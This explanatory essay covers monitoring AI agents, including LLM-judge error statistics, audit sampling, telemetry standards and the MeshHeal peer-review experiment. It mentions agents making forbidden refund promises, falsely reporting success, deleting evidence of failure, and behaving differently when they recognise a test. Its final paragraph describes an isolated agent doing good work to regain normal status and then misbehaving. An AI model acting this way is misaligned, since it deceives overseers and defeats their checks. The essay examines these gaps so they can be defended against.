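OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but no test that measured sycophancy. An operator can avoid this gap by writing the rules first and deriving the measurements from them. The refund agent from the first section is a convenient example because the retailer already had a refund policy.

### Turning a policy into rules

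The retailer needs to state what the agent may do, what it must do and what it may not claim. A short version might look like this:

| | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May do | Refund up to $100 for an item returned within 30 days | Order and payment records |
| Must do | Confirm the customer's identity, and hand larger refunds to a person | Trace |
| May not claim | That a refund is approved or paid when the payment system shows otherwise, or that a policy exists when it does not | Conversation, payment records and written policy |

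Software specifications usually cover what a program may and must do. An agent also needs rules about what it can claim, because customers act on what it tells them. For example, the refund agent's only fault was making 12 promises.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used four similar rules to judge agents in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agents had to avoid unauthorized changes, get amounts right, verify identities and resist customers who tried to persuade them to break policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

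Narrow rules are easier to check than broad ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or a truncated answer. For each judge, the team also wrote down which decision its results should support and checked that no condition in its instructions excused a case that another flagged.

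### Counting tasks instead of requests

Availability is usually measured by request, but one refund can take ten model and tool calls, and all of them can succeed while the customer gets a false answer. If 12 of 1,000 ten-call tasks go wrong, with one bad call in each, the failure rate is 0.12% by call and 1.2% by task, and customers experience the task rate.

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the individual steps look better than the overall result. A group of agents kept reviewing its own work and repeatedly produced the correct answer, but never delivered it. A judge that read only the stored text could count this as a success.

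The retailer also has to decide when a task ends. A refund conversation may finish in five minutes, but the bank may reject the payment two days later, and the customer may dispute the amount after a week. The retailer could give each task a provisional verdict the same day and a final one after 30 days. If the customer returns the next morning about the same refund, both sessions belong to one task.

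### Six indicators and their blind spots

Each of the following indicators is a ratio, and each misses something.

| Indicator | Ratio | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Tool calls the rules allow / all tool calls | Forbidden promises, which need no tool call |
| Accurate claims | Claims that match the system of record / claims that have a record | Omissions, and claims without a record |
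| Confirmed outcomes | Tasks whose recorded result is still correct after 30 days / tasks reported as complete | Harm that appears later |
| Required handovers | Tasks handed to a person / tasks that required it | Needless handovers |
| Agreement across runs | Repeated runs with the same result / all repeated runs | An agent that is wrong every time |
| Reversed results | Tasks that a user or employee had to undo / completed tasks | Errors that please the customer |

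On the refund agent's bad day, the measure of permitted actions could have stayed at 100%, because it counts only tool calls and a promise is not a tool call. The 12 promises would have shown up in the measure of accurate claims, but in reversed results only after the finance staff refused to pay.

The denominator matters as much as the indicator. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 tasks require a handover and the agent hands over 34 of them. It has followed the rule in 85% of the cases where the rule applied, but a report that counts all 1,000 tasks would show 99.4% compliance. An agent that hands every task to a person would score 100% on either measure, so the retailer should also count needless handovers. To find all 40 tasks, someone has to examine those that the agent did not hand over.

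To measure agreement across runs, Rabanser and colleagues repeat each task five times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The consistency score for the task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always promises a forbidden refund therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The score is also slightly too high for an unpredictable agent, since one that succeeds at random half the time would still average 0.2 over five runs. The retailer would need to run these tests on a copy of its systems, because five live runs could pay the same refund five times.

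Checking whether the agent takes the same path each time is less useful. Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in which agents called which others averaged 0.86, but the similarity in the order of calls averaged 0.65. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar actions in varying order. A changed order is therefore weak evidence of a fault, although an auditor may still want a fixed order where the law or company policy requires one.

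### Published measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
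| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly |

Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by these measures. Most handled tool faults well, but many still did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the measures will stay useful longer than the scores.

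Recent models had become better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rated at 80% confidence succeeded about 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence can't be used to decide which tasks to hand over. Confidence is useful for that decision only if it is higher on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. Recent models had improved in this respect on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on the research tasks.

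The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with minor violations in 4% both score 0.99, but a retailer is unlikely to regard them as equal. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall average because an average can hide rare, severe harm.

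The same objection applies to any single health score. If five of the retailer's indicators are at 100% and accurate claims are at 94%, the average is 99%, which looks reassuring. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 signals into one score from 0 to 100 and forecasts it eight hours ahead. Over 15 days, 99.65% of the forecasts were within 10 points of the later score. But the score ranged over only 39 points, which makes close forecasts easier, and the comparison doesn't test whether the score reflects the quality of the agents' work.

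### What an LLM judge's flags are worth

An LLM judge's sensitivity is the share of bad tasks it flags, and its specificity is the share of good tasks it clears. Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of 10,000 tasks are bad.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good tasks | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
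| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge looks accurate, but three out of four of its flags are false because good tasks are much more common than bad ones. A dashboard that reports the flagged rate would show 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of bad tasks.

An operator who knows the judge's accuracy can correct for this. Flags come from bad tasks that the judge catches and good tasks that it wrongly flags:

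flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

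The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from tasks that people have labeled, and small errors in those estimates change the result a lot. If the retailer believed the judge's specificity was 96%, the formula would give a bad-task rate of 3.3%. At 93%, it would give a negative rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By its variance formula, labels for 500 good and 100 bad tasks would leave a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either side of the 2%. If people instead labeled 600 tasks chosen at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues also find that the correction does better than human labels alone only for some combinations of fault rate and judge accuracy. It does worse for a rare fault with this judge.

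The judge is much better at finding bad tasks than at counting them. People who read the 650 flagged tasks would find 160 bad ones, while 650 tasks chosen at random would contain about 13. The retailer therefore needs people to read the flagged tasks to find and repair faults, and a random sample to estimate how many tasks are bad.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can create a false difference between two versions of an agent when the judge is not equally accurate on both. Suppose a new version of the refund agent also fails 2% of the time but writes longer answers, and the judge clears only 94% of its good tasks. The judge would flag 7.5% of the new version's tasks, and a correction still based on 95% would put its failure rate at 3.3%. The retailer might withdraw a version that was no worse than the old one.

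### When the judge is the faulty part

MagicSchool ran into these problems with its judges. Over six months, they ran 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the failures and did not confirm 94% of them. Separately, a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. MagicSchool's products had not changed, but its staff had to spend time establishing that.

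The company chose the judge model separately for each rule and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear, material failures counted. For most rules, it also ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run agreed. With these changes, flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

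Requiring agreement can also hide real faults. If three runs of the retailer's judge made their errors independently, requiring all three to flag a task would cut false flags from 490 to about one, but it would also cut the bad tasks caught from 160 to 102. Runs of the same model share many errors, so both effects would probably be smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues found that their revised judges caught all 570 severe failures written for the test. But those failures were all unmistakable violations, and a judge told to pass anything debatable might miss a forbidden refund that the agent had promised in vague, polite language.

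LLM judges do worst on difficult cases. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on model-written database queries. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.42 on randomly chosen questions and 0.04 on those the judge had flagged. Selecting only flagged cases tends to lower kappa because the judge's verdicts then vary little, but these are the cases that staff would be asked to investigate. Four new prompts made the judge miss faults instead of inventing them, and none brought kappa close to the 0.72 that a different model reached.

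Identifying why an agent failed is harder than telling whether it failed. Ma and colleagues gave three judges the same final answers, correct solutions and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right but not on what had gone wrong. When one system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge called this an empty answer and another called it a wrong fact. All three also had trouble recognizing timeouts and crashes because they saw no data from the run.

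*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best unaided model tested, GPT-5.1, attributed failures correctly only 18.15% of the time. The paper's tool divides a trace into steps and checks each against a defined rule, which raised accuracy on a set of planted failures to between 28% and 54%, depending on the setup. Until diagnosis improves, an operator can trust a judge's count of bad tasks more than a chart of their causes.

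Operators also need to monitor the judge over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the judge's version and threshold with every result, and retesting it against human labels after any change to the model, the instructions, the subject matter or the answer format. It also warns against reviewing only cases where the judge and a person disagree, because this misses errors that the judge shares with other automated checks.

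### How many tasks to check

An audit can find no faults even when some tasks are bad. If a fraction *r* of all tasks is bad, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen tasks is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so an audit of 300 tasks without a single fault is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tasks checked. To support a claim that 99.9% of tasks are good, the retailer would need to check about 3,000 tasks without finding a fault. If the true failure rate were 1.2%, as on the refund agent's bad day, more than half of 50-task audits would find no faults.

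Detecting a change takes many more tasks. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a new version has raised the failure rate from 2% to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. The number of tasks needed from each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²

or about 3,800. At five minutes a task, reading 7,600 conversations would take a person more than 600 hours.

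The retailer could compare the judge's flags instead. With the judge described above, the flagged rate would rise only from 6.5% to 7.25%, since most flags are false either way. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 17,900 tasks per version. This may still cost less than human labeling, because labels from the reference standard cost about 16 times as much as judge scores in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). At that ratio, 17,900 judged tasks cost as much as about 1,100 human labels. The comparison is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions, which the retailer would have to check with a smaller set of human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a way to combine such a set with many judge verdicts.

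### The customers an average leaves out

Measuring user-uptime showed that a service can handle most requests correctly while failing most of its users. An agent's average failure rate can likewise hide a small group that it serves badly. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 10,000 tasks are in Spanish, and the agent fails at 90 of those and 110 of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but the rate is 30% for tasks in Spanish and 1.1% for the others.

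A random audit of 300 tasks would include about nine in Spanish, of which perhaps three would be failures, and an auditor could easily attribute those to chance. If the retailer instead audited 60 tasks from each language, it would expect 18 failures in the Spanish group. To calculate an overall failure rate, it would then have to weight each language's rate by that language's share of all tasks.

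This works only for groups that someone thought to separate. The Claude Code caching bug harmed users who resumed a session after an hour, and few operators would have thought to separate those users in advance. Checking every possible group raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. An operator can treat such alarms as leads and check them on fresh tasks.

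### What current standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats so that monitoring tools from different companies can exchange data. Its conventions for generative AI describe a trace as a tree of spans, each a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for each agent call, with fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the token count, the type of any error and the reason the model stopped writing.

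All of these can look normal when the refund agent makes a forbidden promise. The error field is empty, the token count is ordinary, and the model stopped because it had finished its answer. The promise appears only in the conversation text, which the conventions make optional to record. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default because they can contain sensitive data. An operator who accepts the defaults therefore gets operational signals but little data for deriving behavioral ones.

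OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation result that can hold a judge's verdict, with a name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A separate error field lets an operator distinguish a judge that crashed from one that found no fault, which some of Wu's checks failed to do. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, points out that OpenTelemetry carries such scores but does not produce them.

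The evaluation result has no dedicated field for the judge's model or version. If MagicSchool had stored only the standard fields, its records would have shown the pass rate falling from 97% to 11% but not the upgrade that caused the drop. The general list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also doesn't include one for whether a refund later reached the customer or whether an employee reversed it. To find out, the retailer would have to join the trace to its payment records using an identifier such as an order number.

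The conventions are still changing. They have moved to their own repository, and their status remains "Development". Operators who build on them now will probably have to rename fields later.

### Planted tasks, user reports and human audits

An operator can send the agent planted tasks with known correct answers, much as a cloud provider sends test requests. The retailer might pose as a customer who wants a refund after 45 days and check that the agent refuses. With planted tasks, the operator can test how the agent handles rare situations without waiting for them to occur, and can check whether a judge still catches a given fault. The tasks need test accounts so that the agent does not pay out real money, and they must resemble real requests because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

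Planted tasks also need correct answer keys, and there must be enough of them. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Faulty keys could make an agent that was confident and right look overconfident. Having too few tasks leaves a judge's sensitivity uncertain. One of MagicSchool's judges caught all 12 of the severe failures planted for it, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extended down to 73.5%. For a judge that caught all 79 of its cases, the lower limit was 95.4%.

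User reports are easy to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test, as they did with Claude Code. But they come only from people who noticed a problem and bothered to report it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate. The retailer can also count reversals, which staff already record, but these too depend on someone noticing the error.

Of these methods, only human audits of random tasks can estimate a fault rate when nobody knows in advance which faults to look for. They are also the most expensive and intrusive. Auditors have to read private conversations, which may include addresses, health problems and payment details. In its advice on monitoring agents, CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, treats removing personal data from audit records as non-negotiable.

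Removing personal data can also remove evidence an auditor needs, such as the order number used to check whether the agent stated the right refund. The harness could run that check before it redacts the conversation, then store only the result and the redacted text. The retailer could also replace each customer's identity with a consistent code, so that an auditor can follow a task across sessions without knowing who the customer is. Neither measure protects a customer who can be identified from the details of their story, so the retailer still needs to limit who can read the conversations and how long it keeps them.

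CNCF recommends that people review only the sessions that automated analysis flags as unusual. This makes sense for finding faults, but in the retailer's case it would leave 40 bad tasks unreviewed among the 9,350 that the judge cleared. Random samples of 300 cleared tasks would each contain one or two bad ones on average, enough to show over several months whether the judge's miss rate has risen.

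### Is this ordinary monitoring?

Many practitioners treat the problem as ordinary monitoring with better indicators. They add prompts, tool calls and costs to dashboards that already show latency and error rates, and they use an evaluation service to score the answers. Google Cloud's dashboards, for example, show error rates and token use, while a separate service assesses quality from stored prompts and responses. CNCF advises operators to set alerts on cost first, because agents that go wrong often loop and use up tokens. Those alerts would catch a runaway agent, but they would miss one that makes false promises without using extra tokens.

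The opposing view is that agents lack the binary, externally observable notion of health that cloud monitoring depends on. *Towards an Agent Operating System* makes this argument by comparison with Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running cloud services, which restarts programs that fail its health checks. An agent can behave differently given the same input, can fail in an open-ended number of ways, and may falsely report success or delete the evidence of a failure. IBM's Steinder and Franke, who wrote the paper, therefore list failure detection among the problems that need new formal theory, and propose audit records that the agent cannot alter.

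A cloud service's health was never really binary either, so the contrast with the cloud is overstated. The stuck ZooKeeper leader answered every health check, and a network that loses 2% of its packets is neither clearly working nor broken. Operators dealt with this by choosing an indicator and a threshold. The retailer can do the same by requiring, for example, that 99.5% of tasks follow the refund policy. An audit can then show, within a margin of error, whether the agent met that threshold last month.

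But such an objective describes a population of past tasks. Kubernetes has to assess a single program within seconds, and a failure rate of 2% doesn't show which current conversation is going wrong. The judge in the example could read each conversation as it happens, but three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The objection is therefore much stronger against automatic repair than against measurement. The open-ended ways an agent can fail are a problem for both, because an indicator can only measure compliance with rules that someone has written down.

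How much this matters depends on the rule. Whether a refund exceeds $100 is a yes-or-no fact visible from outside the agent, and the harness can check it before any money moves. A promise in free text is less clear-cut, so the retailer has to accept some errors or have a person, or perhaps another agent, review the doubtful cases.

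## MeshHeal: an experiment in which agents detect each other's gray failures

Other agents can do some of the reviewing that would take people too long. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network of agents with no central monitor. The agents score one another's work, correct it when the score is low, and stop sending tasks to an agent whose work has declined. Panorama also relied on the components that interact with a failing one, but it collected errors and timeouts, and an agent that answers badly may produce neither.

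Chen and colleagues define a gray failure as a sustained drop below an agent's own normal ability to solve some tasks, while the agent still responds and follows the network's protocol. A single wrong answer does not count, because healthy agents also make mistakes. Possible causes include a change of model, stale memory and a broken tool.

Huang and colleagues defined gray failure as a disagreement between two verdicts, but this definition is based on the agent's actual condition. It suits an experiment, because researchers can degrade an agent on purpose and know exactly when the failure began. But it excludes agents that were faulty from the start. If the refund agent had made forbidden promises since its first day, it would not count, because its performance would never have declined.

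### Review before an output is used

The basic network has six agents, each with several abilities, such as calculation or spatial reasoning. Every task needs two abilities, and no agent has both. An agent does its part and passes the task to the nearest agent with the missing ability. For example, one question asks how many musical instruments are in a list that also contains vegetables. The first agent lists only the instruments, and the second adds them up.

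A neighbor reviews each output before the network uses it:

1. MeshHeal picks a neighbor that has the relevant ability and is not under suspicion itself. The neighbor scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate model calls, and MeshHeal keeps the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the standard deviation of the three scores is at least 0.55, a committee of two reviews the output. It also reviews everything from an agent already under suspicion.
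3. The two reviewers score the output independently, read each other's explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores is final.
4. If the final score is 0.40 or lower, both reviewers write a correction and one of them merges the two. The merged version replaces the original without another review.

In one case, an agent described a shape with three corners as a hexagon. The reviewers first scored this 0 and 0.5. After reading each other's explanations, they both gave it 0 and corrected the answer to "triangle".

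When the median is above 0.40, the disagreement rule applies only if one score is close to 0 and the other two are close to 1, because three scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.58. MeshHeal would accept an output with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 without calling the committee, because their standard deviation is 0.5.

### From normal to watched to isolated

One low score may be bad luck, so MeshHeal also tracks each agent's scores over many tasks. For each output it calculates a shortfall, which is the recent average score of normal neighbors on the same kind of work minus the agent's own score. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls to get x̄. It then compares x̄ with the neighbors' own average shortfalls, which have median m and 25th percentile p₂₅:

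z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10)

The denominator measures how much healthy agents normally vary. It uses only the lower part of the range because a degraded agent that the network has not yet detected would stretch the upper part. The minimum of 0.10 prevents tiny differences from looking important when healthy agents score almost alike.

| State | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | z below 1.2 | Ordinary work and review |
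| Watched | z of 1.2 or more | Ordinary work, with committee review of every output |
| Isolated | z of 2.0 or more twice in a row | No ordinary tasks, though the agent still relays messages |

MeshHeal needs at least three scores for the same kind of work before it changes an agent's state. Suppose an agent's neighbors average 0.90 and vary so little that the denominator is 0.10, and suppose m is zero. If the agent averages 0.87, its z is 0.3 and it stays normal. If it averages 0.75, its z is 1.5 and it becomes watched. If it averages 0.60, its z is 3 and it becomes isolated.

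An isolated agent produces no new evidence, so it could never return without being tested. After every ten tasks, it becomes eligible for a test task, which is real work that matches its abilities. The committee reviews the result. The agent returns to watched status when z falls below 2.0, and to normal status when a later update puts z below 1.2.

Chen and colleagues measure the whole process in tasks. An agent degrades at task b, MeshHeal isolates it at task c, and the agent recovers at task r and returns to normal routing at task u.

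- **Detection delay** is c − b, which resembles a silence span counted in tasks.
- **Closure** means that the agent stays isolated from c until r, apart from test tasks.
- **Reintegration delay** is u − r.

### A failure made by switching models

The experiment used questions with known answers from the benchmarks BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice academic questions). In each run, a network of six healthy agents, all running gpt-oss-120b, first received 252 tasks. The researchers then degraded two of the agents by replacing their model with the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B, leaving their connections and stated abilities unchanged, and gave the network 252 different tasks of the same types. They repeated this with five random seeds, which determined the choice and order of the tasks.

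The MeshHeal experiment switched models because prompts did not reliably restrict what an agent could do. Many studies run every agent on the same model and assign specialties through the system prompt. Chen and colleagues told five models that they were unreliable at certain abilities and compared the results with runs without that statement. The gap in accuracy between assigned and unassigned abilities widened by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. gpt-oss-120b still answered 83.1% of the questions that called for abilities it supposedly lacked. Qwen-2.5-7B became much worse at those questions, but also at the work it was supposed to do well.

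Such prompts can hide routing mistakes, because the wrong agent may solve the task anyway. For this reason, even a healthy agent in the main experiment used the small model for any ability outside its list. The prompt test concerned competence, so it does not show whether an agent would obey an instruction not to do certain work.

### Accuracy, cost and recovery

Chen and colleagues compared MeshHeal with five other systems. Symphony runs three plans in parallel and votes on the result, and SAC takes a majority vote among three teams. RAPS and AgentNet send work to agents with better records. AutoGen has a central manager, which in this test was one of the two degraded agents.

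| System | Accuracy, all agents healthy | Accuracy, two agents degraded | Tokens per task, two agents degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal's small rise in accuracy is within the variation between seeds, and the two phases used different questions. Most of its lead over Symphony comes from MMLU-Pro, where it was 7.2 points ahead, compared with about one point on each of the other benchmarks. With Llama-3.3-70B as the healthy model, Symphony was slightly ahead, at 78.6% to 78.2%. But MeshHeal used roughly half as many tokens as Symphony in every comparison.

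In a second experiment, on MATH, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated them after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks, and closure held in all five runs. Reintegration took about 45 tasks, partly because test tasks are infrequent and old low scores take time to leave the average.

The researchers also copied the six-agent pattern into networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents and degraded a third of the agents. MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent. With 576 agents and less than 1% of the possible connections, accuracy was 81.4%. These sparse networks favored MeshHeal because the researchers ensured that every agent had a suitable reviewer among its neighbors.

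MeshHeal's detector, which compares each agent with its neighbors, was more accurate than simpler detectors. With gpt-oss-120b as the healthy model and Gemma-3-4B as the weak one, a fixed score threshold detected both degraded agents but also isolated all four healthy ones. MeshHeal's detector made no mistakes with this pair or the other pair tested.

But the injected failures were easy to spot. Reviewers scored healthy agents' outputs 0.89 on average and degraded agents' outputs 0.08. The instruction that made Claude Code write less lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. If it had lowered review scores by 0.03, an agent's z would have risen by at most 0.3, far too little for MeshHeal to act.

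### When the reviewers share the fault

Like AWS's outlier detection, a detector that compares neighbors cannot find a decline that affects them all. If every agent's average falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the shortfalls soon settle near zero and the detector classifies every agent as normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbors' scores must still represent healthy performance. The healthy agents in their main test all ran one model, so in a real network like that, a bad update to the model could degrade every agent at once.

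A fixed threshold would detect such a fall, although it is a poor rule for isolating individual agents. An operator could set one on the network's average to alert a person, while MeshHeal continued to compare neighbors.

This works only if the reviewers can still recognize bad work. If the fault also affects their judgment, they give bad outputs high scores and the averages don't fall. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct each other's errors.

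The MeshHeal experiments do not test this case. In the six-agent network, three agents had each ability. The two degraded agents had no abilities in common, so neither could review the other, and two healthy agents always remained for each ability. In the large, fully connected networks, degraded agents with the same abilities could review one another until MeshHeal isolated them, but two-thirds of the agents with each ability stayed healthy.

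The most relevant ablation, a test that removes part of a system to measure its effect, replaced the committee with a single reviewer. On BBH, accuracy with two degraded agents fell from 90.0% to 86.5%, so a second reviewer seems to help even when it runs the same model as the first. The single reviewer also had to write corrections alone, so the test does not show whether the committee judges better or corrects better, or what happens when both reviewers would make the same error. MeshHeal sometimes has only one suitable neighbor, which then fills both places on the committee in separate model calls.

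### How much a second opinion adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If two reviewers wrongly accept bad outputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same bad output is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

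If two reviewers each accept 10% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which would raise that figure to 4.2%, and 0.26 between models from different families, which would raise it to 3.3%. Choosing a reviewer from another family would therefore help only a little. These correlations come from classifiers that read the models' internal activations while the models judged true and false claims, so they may differ for agents that review each other's work.

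Adding more reviewers has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of effective independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for 32 judges. Both studies used questions on which people often disagree, and judges' errors might be less correlated on problems with clearer answers.

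Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and that LLM judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

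Checks can still be useful when they aren't fully independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different model might also misread.

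In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviewers on 150 errors planted in code and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that model's ability may explain the gain. The comparison is also harder to check because the records of the same-model reviews lack the models' raw output.

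*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) points out that discussion between reviewers can make their errors more alike, since agents tend to conform to a majority. MeshHeal's committee showed little sign of this. After it reconsidered the initial verdicts, the share of degraded agents' outputs flagged fell from 90% to 88%, and the false alarm rate on healthy agents' outputs fell from 5.3% to 4.4%.

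A conventional program might be a more independent reviewer than another language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 investment agents review one another, and cautions that a shared model could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding programs whose results do not depend on a language model. Such programs could check some of MeshHeal's tasks. In one puzzle, a degraded agent lost track of who held which ball after five swaps, and a few lines of code could have replayed the swaps to check its answer.

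### Correct answers and forbidden actions

MeshHeal's reviewers judge an output by working out the answer again. This works for a mathematics problem, but a reviewer could not check a promised refund without the retailer's policy and payment records. Reviewers are also instructed not to lower the score when an agent goes beyond its assigned part of a task, so an agent that took a forbidden action on the way to a correct answer could get full marks. This is reasonable in a test of competence, but an operator would have to score separately whether the agent stayed within its permissions and was truthful.

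MeshHeal also depends on its reviewers scoring honestly, and Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of failure to future work. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues designed SAC for networks in which some agents may sway their neighbors toward wrong conclusions. SAC's lower score here does not show that MeshHeal would handle such agents better.

The test tasks have a similar limitation. They are real work, but an isolated agent receives no other tasks, so a capable model could infer that the network was testing it, do good work until it returned to normal operation, and then misbehave.
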